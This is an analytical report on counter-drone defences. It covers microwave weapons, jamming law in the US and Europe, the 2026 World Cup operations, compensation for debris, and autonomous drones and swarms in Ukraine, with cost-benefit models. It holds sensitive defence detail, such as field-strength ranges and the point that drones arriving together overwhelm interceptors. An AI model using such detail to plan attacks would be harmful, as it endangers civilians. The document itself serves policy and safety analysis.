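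Epirus's demonstration leaves little doubt that its microwave weapon can stop many drones at once. But the company ran the demonstration for invited military observers, and a buyer can't assume the weapon would work as well against drones with metal shielding around their electronics.

Epirus also calls the weapon "low-to-no collateral" and says that software can set safety zones where the weapon won't fire. But falling drones can hurt people. If 49 quadcopters fell on a stadium crowd with one person per square metre, roughly half would hit someone. To avoid injuries, a defender needs to stop the swarm over empty ground, before it reaches the crowd.

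### How far other electronics are at risk

Epirus has not published the distance at which its Leonidas microwave weapon endangers other people's electronics. Jafari and Anbarjafari don't give one for their simulated weapon either, but their figures allow an estimate. The simulated weapon's field is 495 volts per metre at 20 metres and halves each time the distance doubles, so it would fall to 10 volts per metre at about 1 kilometre and to 3 at about 3.3 kilometres. Medical equipment for home use typically has to keep working in a field of 10 volts per metre, and household electronics in 3.

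| What the beam can do | 25 kW, continuous | 500 kW pulses, on 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy half of exposed satellite receivers (150 V/m) | 65 m | 295 m |
| Exceed the exposure limit for the public | 161 m | 72 m |
| Exceed the test level for home medical equipment (10 V/m) | 1 km | 4.4 km |
| Exceed the test level for household electronics (3 V/m) | 3.3 km | 15 km |

Jafari and Anbarjafari calculated the distances for people and the 65-metre figure. The others follow from how the field weakens with distance. The pulsed weapon is safer for people, because limits on body heating depend on average power, but much worse for electronics, which a single strong pulse can damage. A safety zone that protects only bystanders' health would therefore be far too small to protect their equipment.

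The two longest distances overstate the practical danger. They apply only in the main beam with a clear line of sight, and a device exposed above its test level might not malfunction. A few short pulses may cause nothing worse than a restart. Walls reduce exposure, and a beam aimed at drones usually points above the houses. Outside the main beam, the distances are much shorter, as with a directional jammer.

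Aircraft are the main concern within the beam. Regulators require the critical systems of modern airliners to withstand pulses of up to 3,000 volts per metre at these frequencies. The simulated weapon exceeds that level only within about 15 metres. Airliners' satellite receivers are less robust, and many older light aircraft never had to meet the standard.

Real weapons probably reach further than the simulated one. If Leonidas destroys drones 2 km away, the field there may well be around 150 volts per metre, and it would fall to 3 volts per metre only 98 km beyond the drone. So a crew has to know what is behind the drone, as with a laser, but across a far wider cone.

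There seems to be no public report of a counter-drone microwave weapon damaging civilian electronics. That is weak evidence of safety, because few of these weapons have operated near civilians. The trial at American bases could provide better evidence, but the Pentagon has said only that it will collect data on performance, cost and maintenance. Field meters at the base fence and in the nearest houses would add little to the trial's cost and give the FAA and the neighbours a measured safety distance.

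## Who may jam or shoot, and who pays for the damage

American soldiers can test microwave weapons on drones because Congress has given the armed forces that power. A stadium owner has no such power, and in most countries would commit a crime by using a jammer or bringing down a drone. A defender generally needs one permission to transmit and another to interfere with an aircraft. Neither permission determines what the defender owes to a neighbouring country or to someone hit by debris.

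### Permission to transmit

Governments license radio transmitters to prevent the kind of interference that jammers cause. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 prohibits jammers in several ways. Section 301 requires permission to transmit, Section 302 bars people from making, importing, selling or using equipment that breaks the technical rules, and Section 333 forbids deliberate interference with licensed or authorised radio communications. Jessica Rosenworcel, then head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio, said of jammers in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, "You can't make them, import them, sell them, ship them, or operate them."

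The ban also covers subtler methods than transmitting noise. In 2014 Marriott paid $600,000 after staff at one of its hotels blocked guests' Wi-Fi hotspots by sending them false disconnect commands.

The main exemption is for the federal government, and in a 2014 order the FCC noted that companies may sell jammers to it for official use. Police had no exemption. In December 2014 the FCC warned police departments and school systems in an advisory that only federal agencies could apply for authorization, according to In Compliance's *FCC Reiterates Jammer Prohibition*.

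British law makes it an offence to use equipment to deliberately interfere with radio, punishable by up to two years in prison. Senior police officers can authorise an exception if they believe it is necessary and proportionate, and since 2021 they have been able to do so to stop drones being used for certain crimes. EU law keeps jammers off the ordinary market by requiring radio equipment to avoid harmful interference, but equipment used only for defence or public security is exempt. France also bans private possession of jammers.

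### Why downing a drone is a crime against an aircraft

The US aircraft sabotage law defines an aircraft as any "contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, fly, or travel in the air". Nobody has to be on board, so a 1 kg quadcopter counts, and the maximum sentence for destroying one is 20 years in prison. Before 2026, the law applied to local police officers as well as private citizens, according to Commercial UAV News.

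Other methods can break other federal laws. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) and on the text of the 2026 federal rule on counter-drone work by police, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The last column applies only to trained police who follow that rule.

| What the defender does | Federal law it may break | Does the 2025 SAFER SKIES Act set that law aside? |
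|---|---|---|
| Shoots, rams or nets the drone | Aircraft sabotage | Yes |
| Takes over its controls | Aircraft piracy, computer fraud | Yes |
| Reads its radio link to find the pilot | Wiretapping and call-tracing laws | Yes |
| Jams or spoofs satellite navigation | Interference with satellites; section 333 of the Communications Act | Only the satellite law |
| Jams its radio link | Section 333 of the Communications Act | No |

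Congress first exempted some defenders in the late 2010s. 6 U.S.C. 124n, passed in 2018, covers the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, and a separate provision covers the Department of Defense. FAA's *Flight Advisory FIFA World Cup 2026* warned drone pilots that all three departments could seize or destroy their aircraft.

These agencies could protect very few places. According to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), stadiums and other venues have asked for federal counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Many of those requests were probably for small events that never needed protection, but even if only one in a hundred was serious, more than 90% of the serious ones went unmet.

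### What local police may now do

The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extended these powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison services. Governors had lobbied for it, and the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* quotes two of them complaining that federal law had "hindered states' ability to take action". The powers expire at the end of 2031.

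The rule that made the Act usable took effect on 1 July 2026. Officers who only detect drones and warn pilots can qualify online, but Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that they may not act against a drone even in an emergency. Officers who do act against drones need a civilian drone pilot's certificate and a two-week course at the FBI's school in Alabama. By 1 July the school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies.

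Under the rule, catching a drone in flight by hand counts as interference and requires the full certificate, but hanging a net on a building requires no certificate. Contractors may maintain the equipment but may not use it on a drone.

Before acting, the officer must conclude that the drone poses a credible threat. One strong indicator can be enough, and flying in restricted airspace is a listed indicator, so a drone flown by a hobbyist who didn't check for restrictions could meet this test. The requirement to use the least disruptive method that works protects bystanders more. The officer must also weigh the threat against falling debris, damage on the ground, disrupted communications and danger to aviation, and may not act if acting would be riskier than not acting.

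This comes close to requiring that d be smaller than h for each drone. The test is right but hard to apply quickly, and officials running the World Cup defences put their decision window at about 90 seconds, according to CSIS. It should help that a commander can order an officer to hold back but not to act against their judgement, and that the agency may not punish an officer who declines in good faith.

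The coordination requirements mostly address F, the harm from running the system. Police must normally notify the federal government 30 days ahead, coordinate with the FAA and get FCC permission to transmit. They must also tell the FAA within five minutes of switching a system on. A call within five minutes could have spared most of the crews who received false collision warnings at Reagan National Airport in 2025, but not the first one, so the coordination beforehand matters more.

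If someone's life is in immediate danger, police can act before making the required notifications, as long as they complete them within two hours. Agencies that knowingly skip federal coordination face fines of up to $100,000 per violation. These fines don't apply to an agency that coordinates properly but then hurts someone.

### The gap over jamming

Congress set aside the sabotage, piracy and wiretapping laws but not the Communications Act. The FCC tried to fill the gap on 2 July 2026. Its *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) lets police transmit for 180 days, using only listed systems that federal agencies have vetted. It also waives 18 parts of the FCC's rules as far as necessary, including those for aviation, maritime and public-safety radio. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*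 explains a separate ruling, which found that police who jam drones under the counter-drone Act share the federal government's immunity, so section 333 doesn't apply to them.

CTIA, which represents the American wireless industry, asked the FCC in August to reconsider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) sets out its case. CTIA argues that Congress could have exempted police from section 333 but didn't. It also argues that this kind of immunity protects people who act for the federal government, while the July rule describes police as acting on their own authority.

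The omission is awkward for the FCC. But the Act allows police to disrupt drones by radio, and it would be odd for Congress to authorise jamming and leave it illegal. A court could rule either way.

CTIA's practical requests don't depend on who is right about the law. It wants police to notify the affected networks before they deploy a jammer and to follow the "stop buzzer" rules, which require that someone who can shut off the transmitter be reachable. It also asked for a monitored pilot programme. CTIA's members have a commercial interest in preventing interference, but preventing it also protects people who need to make emergency calls. The temporary permission expires at the end of December 2026, and any extension would be a good opportunity to add these conditions.

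### The 2026 World Cup

The United States hosted 78 of the tournament's matches in 11 cities in June and July 2026. The head of the White House task force told Good Morning America that all 78 had equipment that could stop drones. The July rule came halfway through the tournament, so for the opening weeks about 60 local officers worked as temporary federal officers under FBI supervision.

Federal and local teams seized more than 700 drones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). In the same announcement, FBI director Kash Patel said "we took down over 700 drones". That is probably an overstatement, because teams on the ground made many of the seizures, and officers who find a pilot can confiscate the drone without bringing it down.

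The Department of Homeland Security logged 145 drone incursions at eight venues in the opening days of the World Cup, according to CSIS. AVweb's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* reports that the department's teams "mitigated" 55 drones (disrupted them or forced them down) between 11 and 16 June and seized 39. If both counts cover the same days, the teams interfered with about 38% of the intruding drones. At least 16 of the 55 were not seized, and it is unclear where those went.

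Hardly any of the pilots meant harm. In Kansas City the largest group was commercial and recreational pilots who hadn't checked the restrictions, according to Ana Healander, whose company supplied the city's airspace software. She told The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) that high-risk flights were "a small slice of the total". Her company sells software that separates careless flights from dangerous ones, so she has a reason to stress the difference, but CSIS reaches the same conclusion about the seizures nationwide. There was still a real danger of attack, and on 16 June federal prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly explosive drones over a martial arts event at the White House.

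The choice of equipment reflected the crowds below. According to CSIS, the only publicly known system that physically caught drones was Fortem's net, and another widely used product took over a drone's link and landed the drone. Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026) reports that Kansas City police also carried "drone guns" that jam signals.

There seems to be no public report that any of this interfered with airliners or phone networks. The Department of Homeland Security had warned in May that uncoordinated systems could interfere with each other, so the apparent lack of trouble is mildly encouraging. It isn't strong evidence, because the official results cover seizures and flight restrictions but not interference. Local police have been required to report harm only since July, and agencies must mark their reports as sensitive. The FBI must compile a list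 of aviation safety incidents caused by police systems and include it in a report to Congress. Publishing that list would give airports and phone companies their first systematic record of such incidents.

### Lithuania and Germany

European governments have expanded their powers against drones, mostly for the military. In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament authorised the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. Earlier rules had allowed this only in narrower cases. The main safeguard is the military's own judgement about what is on the ground below.

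Lack of legal permission does not seem to have been the main obstacle to stopping the stray drones of 2026. A broader power to shoot doesn't help when radar misses the drone or firing is too risky.

Germany's starting point was a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling that struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. That objection doesn't apply to an aircraft with nobody on board, but the armed forces were still limited to steps such as forcing an aircraft to land or firing warning shots.

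In the autumn of 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to let soldiers use weapons against drones, but only if the police ask for help, the drone threatens lives or a critical installation, and there is no other way to stop it. This is much stricter than Lithuania's rule. It makes sense for a country further from the war, where a drone is more likely to belong to a hobbyist and more people live beneath it. But a drone can cross an airport in a minute or two, so a police request that has to pass through several offices will usually arrive too late.

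### Interference that crosses a border

A government that jams lawfully at home may still break its obligations to its neighbours. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, requires members to operate transmitters without causing harmful interference to other countries' services. Its regulations also ban false or misleading signals, which covers spoofing.

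Under Article 48 of the ITU's constitution, however, states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", although these must avoid harmful interference "so far as possible". A defender can argue that a powerful jammer was the only way to protect a refinery. It is harder to argue that a transmitter avoided interference "so far as possible" if it runs on nights without drones or covers frequencies that no drone uses. Neighbours can therefore complain that a state has breached Article 48, but the defending state judges its own compliance.

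In 2025 the ITU board that hears interference complaints called on Russia to stop disrupting satellite navigation in the Baltic region, but the board can't fine a state or switch off a transmitter.

The same year, ICAO found that Russia had infringed the main aviation treaty, but this too was mostly a public rebuke. In October 2025 ICAO's assembly of member states condemned both Russia and North Korea, which has jammed satellite navigation near South Korea on and off since about 2010. Under the treaty, the assembly can suspend a state's vote only after a formal dispute. The Netherlands and Australia brought one against Russia in March 2022 over the Malaysian airliner shot down above Ukraine in 2014. They won in May 2025, and Russia then appealed to the International Court of Justice. The treaty also does not restrict the freedom of action of states at war.

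These decisions have had little visible effect. Helsinki and Warsaw still had significant interference in late November 2026, more than a year after ICAO's finding. Russia failed in 2025 to regain the seat it lost on ICAO's governing council in 2022, but the war in Ukraine alone could explain that. The decisions may be more useful as evidence if a court ever has to decide who pays for an accident.

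### Who pays

People hurt by debris in a war can in principle blame the attacker, but collecting compensation is difficult. The best precedent is the commission the United Nations set up after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which paid out about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue and finished only in 2022. Its rules covered losses from military operations by either side, so a family whose house was hit by part of an American interceptor did not have to prove which side's weapon it came from. There seems to be no comparable body for the 2026 war in the Gulf.

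Within Israel, the state compensates civilians for injuries and property damage from hostile attacks, including harm its own forces cause while responding. It pays without waiting for anyone to establish fault or identify where a fragment came from.

The 32 people injured in Mahazza, in Bahrain, have a much weaker claim to compensation, even though the missile was probably American. The United States has a law for compensating foreigners whom its forces harm abroad, but it excludes harm caused in combat. American commanders made voluntary payments to some victims in Iraq and Afghanistan without admitting fault, and could do so again. Criminal investigations don't settle who pays. When Polish prosecutors called the damage in Wyryki "unavoidable", they were deciding whether to charge the pilots. After the crash of flight 8243, much of the compensation came from an insurer.

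In the United States, someone hurt when a federal agency brings down a drone can sue for negligence, but the government is immune for decisions that involve policy judgement. This immunity generally doesn't apply when an employee ignores a specific mandatory instruction. Detailed coordination rules therefore help victims as well as pilots, because it is much easier to prove that an employee skipped a required step than that they made a bad decision.

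Claims against local police depend mostly on state law. The new federal rule requires agencies to report injuries and damage immediately, but its sections on reporting and penalties don't require them to compensate anyone. Police who comply with the rule may act "notwithstanding" state laws, and a city's lawyers could cite that word to resist a negligence claim.

If police destroy a drone by mistake, its owner faces similar obstacles. Police must make reasonable efforts to check whether a drone is known to be authorised, so an owner with permission to fly would have a fair argument if police hadn't made that effort. But American courts have often refused compensation for property that police damage during a lawful operation, and a drone that police seize under the Act can be forfeited.

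After a drone closure, stranded passengers get help from their airline but nothing from whoever closed the airport. Under EU rules, the airline must offer a refund or another flight, and pay for meals and a hotel during the wait. It doesn't owe the fixed compensation for cancellations, because a drone closure is outside its control. US airlines must refund a cancelled flight if the passenger doesn't travel, but federal law doesn't make them pay for a hotel. An airline could sue the drone's pilot, but nobody has found a pilot in most of the large European closures.

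The people who decide to jam, fire or close airports therefore rarely pay for the damage, so they have little financial reason to choose the less harmful method. A public fund that paid victims without proof of fault, and charged the cost to the agency that ran the defence, would change that. The fund need not be expensive. At €10 million per life, the value used earlier for airport closures, compensation for the eight people probably killed by debris in the Emirates would cost about €28,000 for each drone or missile engaged, which is about 1% of the price of a Patriot missile. Compensation for injuries would add to that.

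### Strict or loose permission

The case for wider powers is that a stadium or power station can't wait for one of a few dozen trained officers to arrive from another city. Refusing permission also does harm, but nobody records it as the regulator's fault. The new rule requires police to record part of this problem by counting the requests for protection from airports and infrastructure owners that they can't meet. The FBI must use these counts to advise Congress on whether owners should get their own powers.

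The case against letting more agencies jam or shoot down drones is that the worst documented failures in America, the false warnings at Reagan National and the laser firing near El Paso, involved agencies that already had permission. Funk (2026) warns in *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones* that giving the power to more agencies could make such incidents more likely. If one operation in 200 went ahead without the necessary call to air traffic control, the 77 events that federal teams covered would produce less than one failure in total, while 46 local agencies each covering 40 events a year would produce about nine a year.

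Training more officers won't fix that, since the federal crews were trained too. Standing approval for a particular device at a particular kind of site would help more, because it leaves fewer steps for a crew to forget. The Pentagon's laser agreement with the FAA already allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). The police rule also lets the FAA approve combinations of equipment, location and airspace in advance, after which police only have to notify the agency. The FAA could start with systems that take over a drone's link or catch it in a net, which do little harm when they fail. Approval for jammers near airports should wait until the agency has settled how much radio emission is safe there.

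## Autonomous drones and swarms

Taking over a drone's radio link is one of the least harmful ways to stop it, but it fails if the drone doesn't need one. An autonomous drone can navigate or find its target using onboard computing instead of a pilot's commands. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use drones with some of this ability. Such drones push defenders towards weapons that drop wreckage on the people below.

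### What drones can do alone

The most widespread of these abilities is the camera lock that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. This was rare in 2024. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones that year, but only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The military news site Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

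The fixed-wing type has a range of 30 to 200 km and costs thousands of dollars, according to the Singapore institute RSIS (2026). Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by drones of this class in May 2026. The strikes are well documented, but outsiders can't tell how often software did the final steering.

In interviews for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, soldiers and manufacturers said that such guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Some of the interviewees sell the equipment, and The Strategist reports that some of the targeting systems that makers rushed to the front earlier in the war did not prove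 effective. The actual gain may therefore be smaller than claimed, though even half of it would be large.

Drones can also fly the middle of the route without satellite navigation. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes groups of cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a chosen point without GPS. Software plans routes that avoid collisions, and one operator takes manual control of each drone only in the final minutes. A battalion that adopted the system doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare but credits this partly to secure communications, which a strong enough jammer might still disrupt.

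Russia has built AI into some of the strike drones it sends against Ukrainian cities, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

It is much less clear whether any drone has found, chosen and attacked a target with no person involved. CSIS's 2025 study found no such system on the Ukrainian battlefield. An April 2026 CSIS report concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in about mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed this, and that a drone without a link may leave no operator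 log or video to check.

In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer in Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides could already do this but rarely did. This account fits the other evidence best. In September 2026, the news agency УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* still reported that software could not fully replace the operator. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

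### Swarms and mass attacks

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, unlike a mass attack, in which many drones are launched together without coordination. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes people for routinely calling large Shahed attacks swarms.

Ukraine has recently launched mass drone attacks on Russia. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 1,336 drones on the night of 15–16 November 2026 (ABC News, *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026). It claimed more than 1,200 on the night before 28 November (CNA, *Russia says shot down more than 1,200 Ukraine drones overnight*, 2026) and more than 1,000 the next night (Scripps News, *4 dead in attacks in Ukraine, Russia*, 2026). On 3 December it claimed 918 over more than 20 regions (Deccan Chronicle, *Russia Says It Shot Down 918 Ukrainian Drones in Overnight Attack*,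 2026). These are Russia's own counts and leave out the drones that got through, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The reports contain no evidence that these drones communicated with each other, and they didn't need to. One team, or even one operator, can direct tens of long-range drones with route-planning software, according to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*.

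Real swarms are small. The best evidence is on software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used the software in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and tests had reached 25. In a typical operation, one drone scouts a trench and two attack it, and the software cuts the team from nine people to three.

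Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. Alex Fink is Swarmer's American chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the officer's account supports it if three drones count as a swarm. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told AFP that swarms were still in testing, and a deputy commander-in-chief expected mass use "in the coming years". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells guidance for individual drones, called swarms "totally overhyped". All of these claims can be true, because groups of three to eight drones have flown in combat and groups of hundreds apparently have not.

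If a swarm coordinates by radio, the defender can try to jam its links. Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, point out that one broken link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole group. Drones that each steer by their own camera don't need these links, so a mass attack of this simpler kind may be harder to jam.

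### How autonomy moves the costs

Autonomy defeats the least harmful defences first. It removes the signals that jamming and takeover need, and it can leave police with no nearby pilot to ask to land the drone. The remaining weapons all bring the drone down close to where they stop it.

A jammer interferes with airliners and phones just as much when it stops one drone in twenty as when it stops half of them. As more drones steer by camera, p therefore falls in the break-even condition, p·N·(h − d) > F, while F stays the same. Raising the jammer's power has no effect on a drone that is steering by camera, but defenders may still do it because many drones use satellites for part of the route. Better antennas on those drones already require stronger jamming, which reaches airliners out to the horizon.

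Jamming may also remove a safeguard. A pilot who sees a child beside the target can call off the attack, but a drone that locked on before losing its link will continue without the pilot. In the past, most drones that lost their link crashed.

Autonomy does reduce one kind of collateral harm. A drone that navigates well by camera is less likely to drift into Latvia or Finland after Russia interferes with its satellite signals. This would make neighbouring countries safer but expose people near the target to more of the attack.

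Large numbers of drones create separate problems, even if each drone is simple. The first is that defenders run out of interceptors. According to a Vrije Universiteit Brussel policy brief (Wouters, 2026), the United States fired more than 5,000 munitions in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and used roughly 30–40% of its stocks of two main interceptor missiles. At that rate, the rest would have lasted another six to nine days.

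The timing of an attack can matter as much as the number of interceptors in stock. Suppose a crew with interceptor drones can reach a Shahed during ten minutes of its flight, and each attempt takes five minutes. If 100 Shaheds arrive at even intervals over five hours, two crews can make an attempt at every one. If all 100 arrive at once, making one attempt at each takes 50 crews. An attacker can therefore beat a defence that has plenty of interceptors by making the drones arrive together.

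Many interceptions over one place also concentrate the harm. On 15–16 November, according to Moscow's mayor, Ukraine sent about 600 drones towards the city, and defenders shot down 191 of them on the approach. If all 191 had fallen on a city whose residents had been warned, the earlier estimate of one death per 120 interceptions would imply about 1.6 deaths, though many probably came down outside the built-up area. If even a tenth of the wrecks held live warheads, disposal teams had 19 sites to clear by morning. In Krasnodar the same night, drone debris fell on a home and injured six people.

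### One hundred drones against a city

The example compares four defences against 100 Shahed-type drones attacking a city whose residents have been warned. In case (a) the drones depend on satellites or a link to a pilot, and in case (b) they navigate by camera. All harm is measured in expected deaths.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a drone that gets through (h) | 0.04 deaths | Measured, on one night in Ukraine |
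| Drones that jamming stops | (a) 40%, (b) 5% | Assumed; Ukraine has claimed nearly half on some nights |
| Harm from a jammed drone | 0.01 deaths | Assumed: one in four still comes down in the city |
| Harm from jamming to flights (F) | 0.1 deaths | Assumed: 500 flights in range with 200 people each, and a one-in-a-million added risk per flight |
| Missiles | 40 available, each with an 80% chance of a hit | Assumed |
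| Interceptor drones launched in time | 100 | Assumed |
| Success rate of interceptor drones | 68% | Measured, by the Ukrainian government's account |
| Harm from debris per hit | 0.008 deaths for a missile, 0.007 for an interceptor drone | Assumed, from the earlier estimate for a warned city |
| Microwave weapons | Reach 20 drones and disable 90% of them | Assumed |
| Harm from a drone that microwaves bring down | 0.026 deaths | Assumed: an 80% chance that the warhead explodes on the ground |

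The value of h comes from the Russian attack on Ukraine on 15–16 November. ABC News reports that Ukraine stopped 131 of 158 drones and that one person died in Dnipro, which gives one death for the 27 drones that got through. A single death is weak evidence, and later reports may have added others, but the value at least comes from a country where drones regularly hit cities. The figure for the Emirates was 0.012.

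Without defence, the 100 drones would kill four people on average. The table gives the number of drones each method stops and the lives it saves after subtracting the harm it does.

| Method | (a) Drones stopped | (a) Lives saved | (b) Drones stopped | (b) Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 40 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Missiles | 32 | 1.0 | 32 | 1.0 |
| Interceptor drones | 68 | 2.2 | 68 | 2.2 |
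| Microwaves | 18 | 0.3 | 18 | 0.3 |

Interceptor drones rank first in both cases. In this example, autonomy does not reduce the protection of a city that relies on them, but it removes almost all the protection of a city that relies on jamming. With these inputs, a jammer has to stop more than 3.3% of the drones to do more good than harm. If only 30 drones came, the threshold would be 11%, and the jammer would do net harm against autonomous drones.

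Microwave weapons do poorly in a city because their reach of about 2 km covers little of it, and because the drones fall with their warheads intact. They would do much better at a power station on the edge of town, where every drone has to fly past the weapon and the wreckage lands on empty ground. When Epirus brought down 49 quadcopters at once in a demonstration, there were no houses below.

The least certain inputs are the number of interceptor drones that crews can launch in time and the risk that jamming adds to each flight. If all the drones arrive together and the city has only 20 crews, the crews can launch 40 interceptors, which stop 27 drones and save 0.9 lives. Jamming then becomes the best choice against guided drones, saving 1.1 lives, and missiles become the best choice against autonomous drones, saving 1.0. These margins are too small to rely on, but they show that a city with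 few crews loses jamming, its best alternative to interceptors, when the drones stop depending on signals.

The risk that jamming adds to flights matters mainly when the drones are autonomous. If that risk is one in a billion per flight, jamming saves 0.15 lives against autonomous drones and is worth adding to the other methods. If it is one in 500,000, the upper limit that airline data allow, jamming causes 0.05 more deaths than it prevents. Against guided drones, jamming saves about one life or more at either risk level. A defender who can't tell which kind is coming could start the jammer and switch it off if the drones keep to their course.

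The value of h is also uncertain, but interceptor drones remain the first choice. At the Emirati value, they still save the most lives, while microwaves over the city would do more harm than good.

A real defence would combine these methods, and each would then save fewer lives than it does alone because the others would already have brought down some of the drones. Price also matters when stocks are limited. At the prices given earlier, the 40 missiles would cost $16 million to $40 million and 100 interceptor drones about $300,000. Wouters lists an American interceptor, the Merops Surveyor, at $15,000, so 100 of those would cost $1.5 million.

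### One quadcopter at an airport

An airport can pause flights on the affected runway, which removes most of the danger to passengers. The remaining harm is the delay. Suppose the closure costs €10,000 a minute. A Mavic 4 Pro can fly for at most 51 minutes on one battery, so if nobody stops it, the airport loses up to €510,000, which is close to the lower estimate for an average German incident.

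The battery life is the manufacturer's figure, and the other figures are assumptions. Takeover works on 70% of piloted drones and ends the closure in five minutes. Jamming works on 80% and takes two minutes, but it also affects 50 aircraft carrying 150 people each and adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each person. At €10 million per life, that risk costs €75,000. A net-carrying drone catches half of its targets within ten minutes, whether they are piloted or autonomous.

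| Method | Benefit against a piloted drone | Benefit against an autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | €322,000 | Nothing |
| Jamming | €317,000 | A loss of about €50,000, if it stops 5% |
| Net-carrying drone | €205,000 | €205,000 |

Takeover is the best choice for the piloted drone, and the net is best for the autonomous one. If the drone has only 15 minutes of battery left, the net's benefit shrinks to €25,000, and waiting is nearly as good. These conclusions don't apply to a drone carrying explosives towards a full terminal, because the harm would be mostly to people and a faster, rougher method could be justified.

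### Software on the defending side

Defenders also use AI, and so far its clearest benefit is in detection. The Ukrainian system Zvook recognises drones by their sound up to 4.8 km away and reports them within 12 seconds, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%, according to The Decoder. Each station costs about $500. The network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, which would take at least 276 stations, costing about $140,000 in total.

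Even a low false alarm rate leaves work for people. If 1.6% of harmless engine sounds set off an alarm, and each station hears 50 such sounds a day, 276 stations would raise about 220 false alarms a day. Software can remove many of them by comparing each alarm with radar, neighbouring stations and the positions that airliners broadcast. Such a check might have stopped soldiers in Denmark from firing 43 shots at what was probably a distant airliner.

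A person has little time to check. Sound takes 14 seconds to travel 4.8 km, and the system needs up to 12 more. After those 26 seconds, a Shahed flying at 180 km/h is about 70 seconds from the microphone, and a jet-powered one at 500 km/h is less than 10 seconds away. A city behind many stations gets much earlier warning, but a town near the front or the coast may not.

Software also helps to steer interceptors. According to Wouters, a person locks on to the target, and a chip on the interceptor then follows the target's shape even if jamming cuts the radio link. This matters to bystanders because a crew can keep flying these interceptors beside its own jammers. The software also lets less experienced pilots hit more often, so fewer interceptors fall to the ground still carrying their explosive charges. But it follows whatever target the person chose, and a wrong choice is harder to correct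 when the interceptor is faster.

### Letting software decide to fire

The next step would be for software to choose the target and launch without human approval. The main argument for this is lack of time. If 100 drones arrive within ten minutes, one supervisor has six seconds for each, too little for a real check. Destroying a drone also kills nobody on board, so the moral objection to machines that choose to kill people applies with less force.

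People also make bad decisions under this pressure. Soldiers in Texas shot down another agency's drone, and air defences in Kuwait reportedly shot down three allied fighters. A fair test of the software would compare its mistakes with those of tired crews working at night.

The first argument against automatic launches is that they can hit the wrong targets. Suppose they raise the number of drones stopped in the 100-drone example from 68 to 80, which saves about 0.4 lives per attack. That gain disappears if the chance of bringing down an airliner with 150 people aboard exceeds one in 375 per attack. With an attack every night, a system at that limit would destroy an airliner about once a year. No government would accept that, so breaking even on lives is far too weak a test, and the aviation standard is a better one.

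The risk of accidentally hitting a crewed aircraft depends heavily on the weapon. An interceptor drone that flies at 300 km/h can't catch an airliner at cruising speed, though it could reach a helicopter or an airliner about to land. A Patriot missile can hit almost any aircraft in its range. Launching small interceptors automatically at low altitude in closed airspace is therefore much easier to justify than firing missiles automatically.

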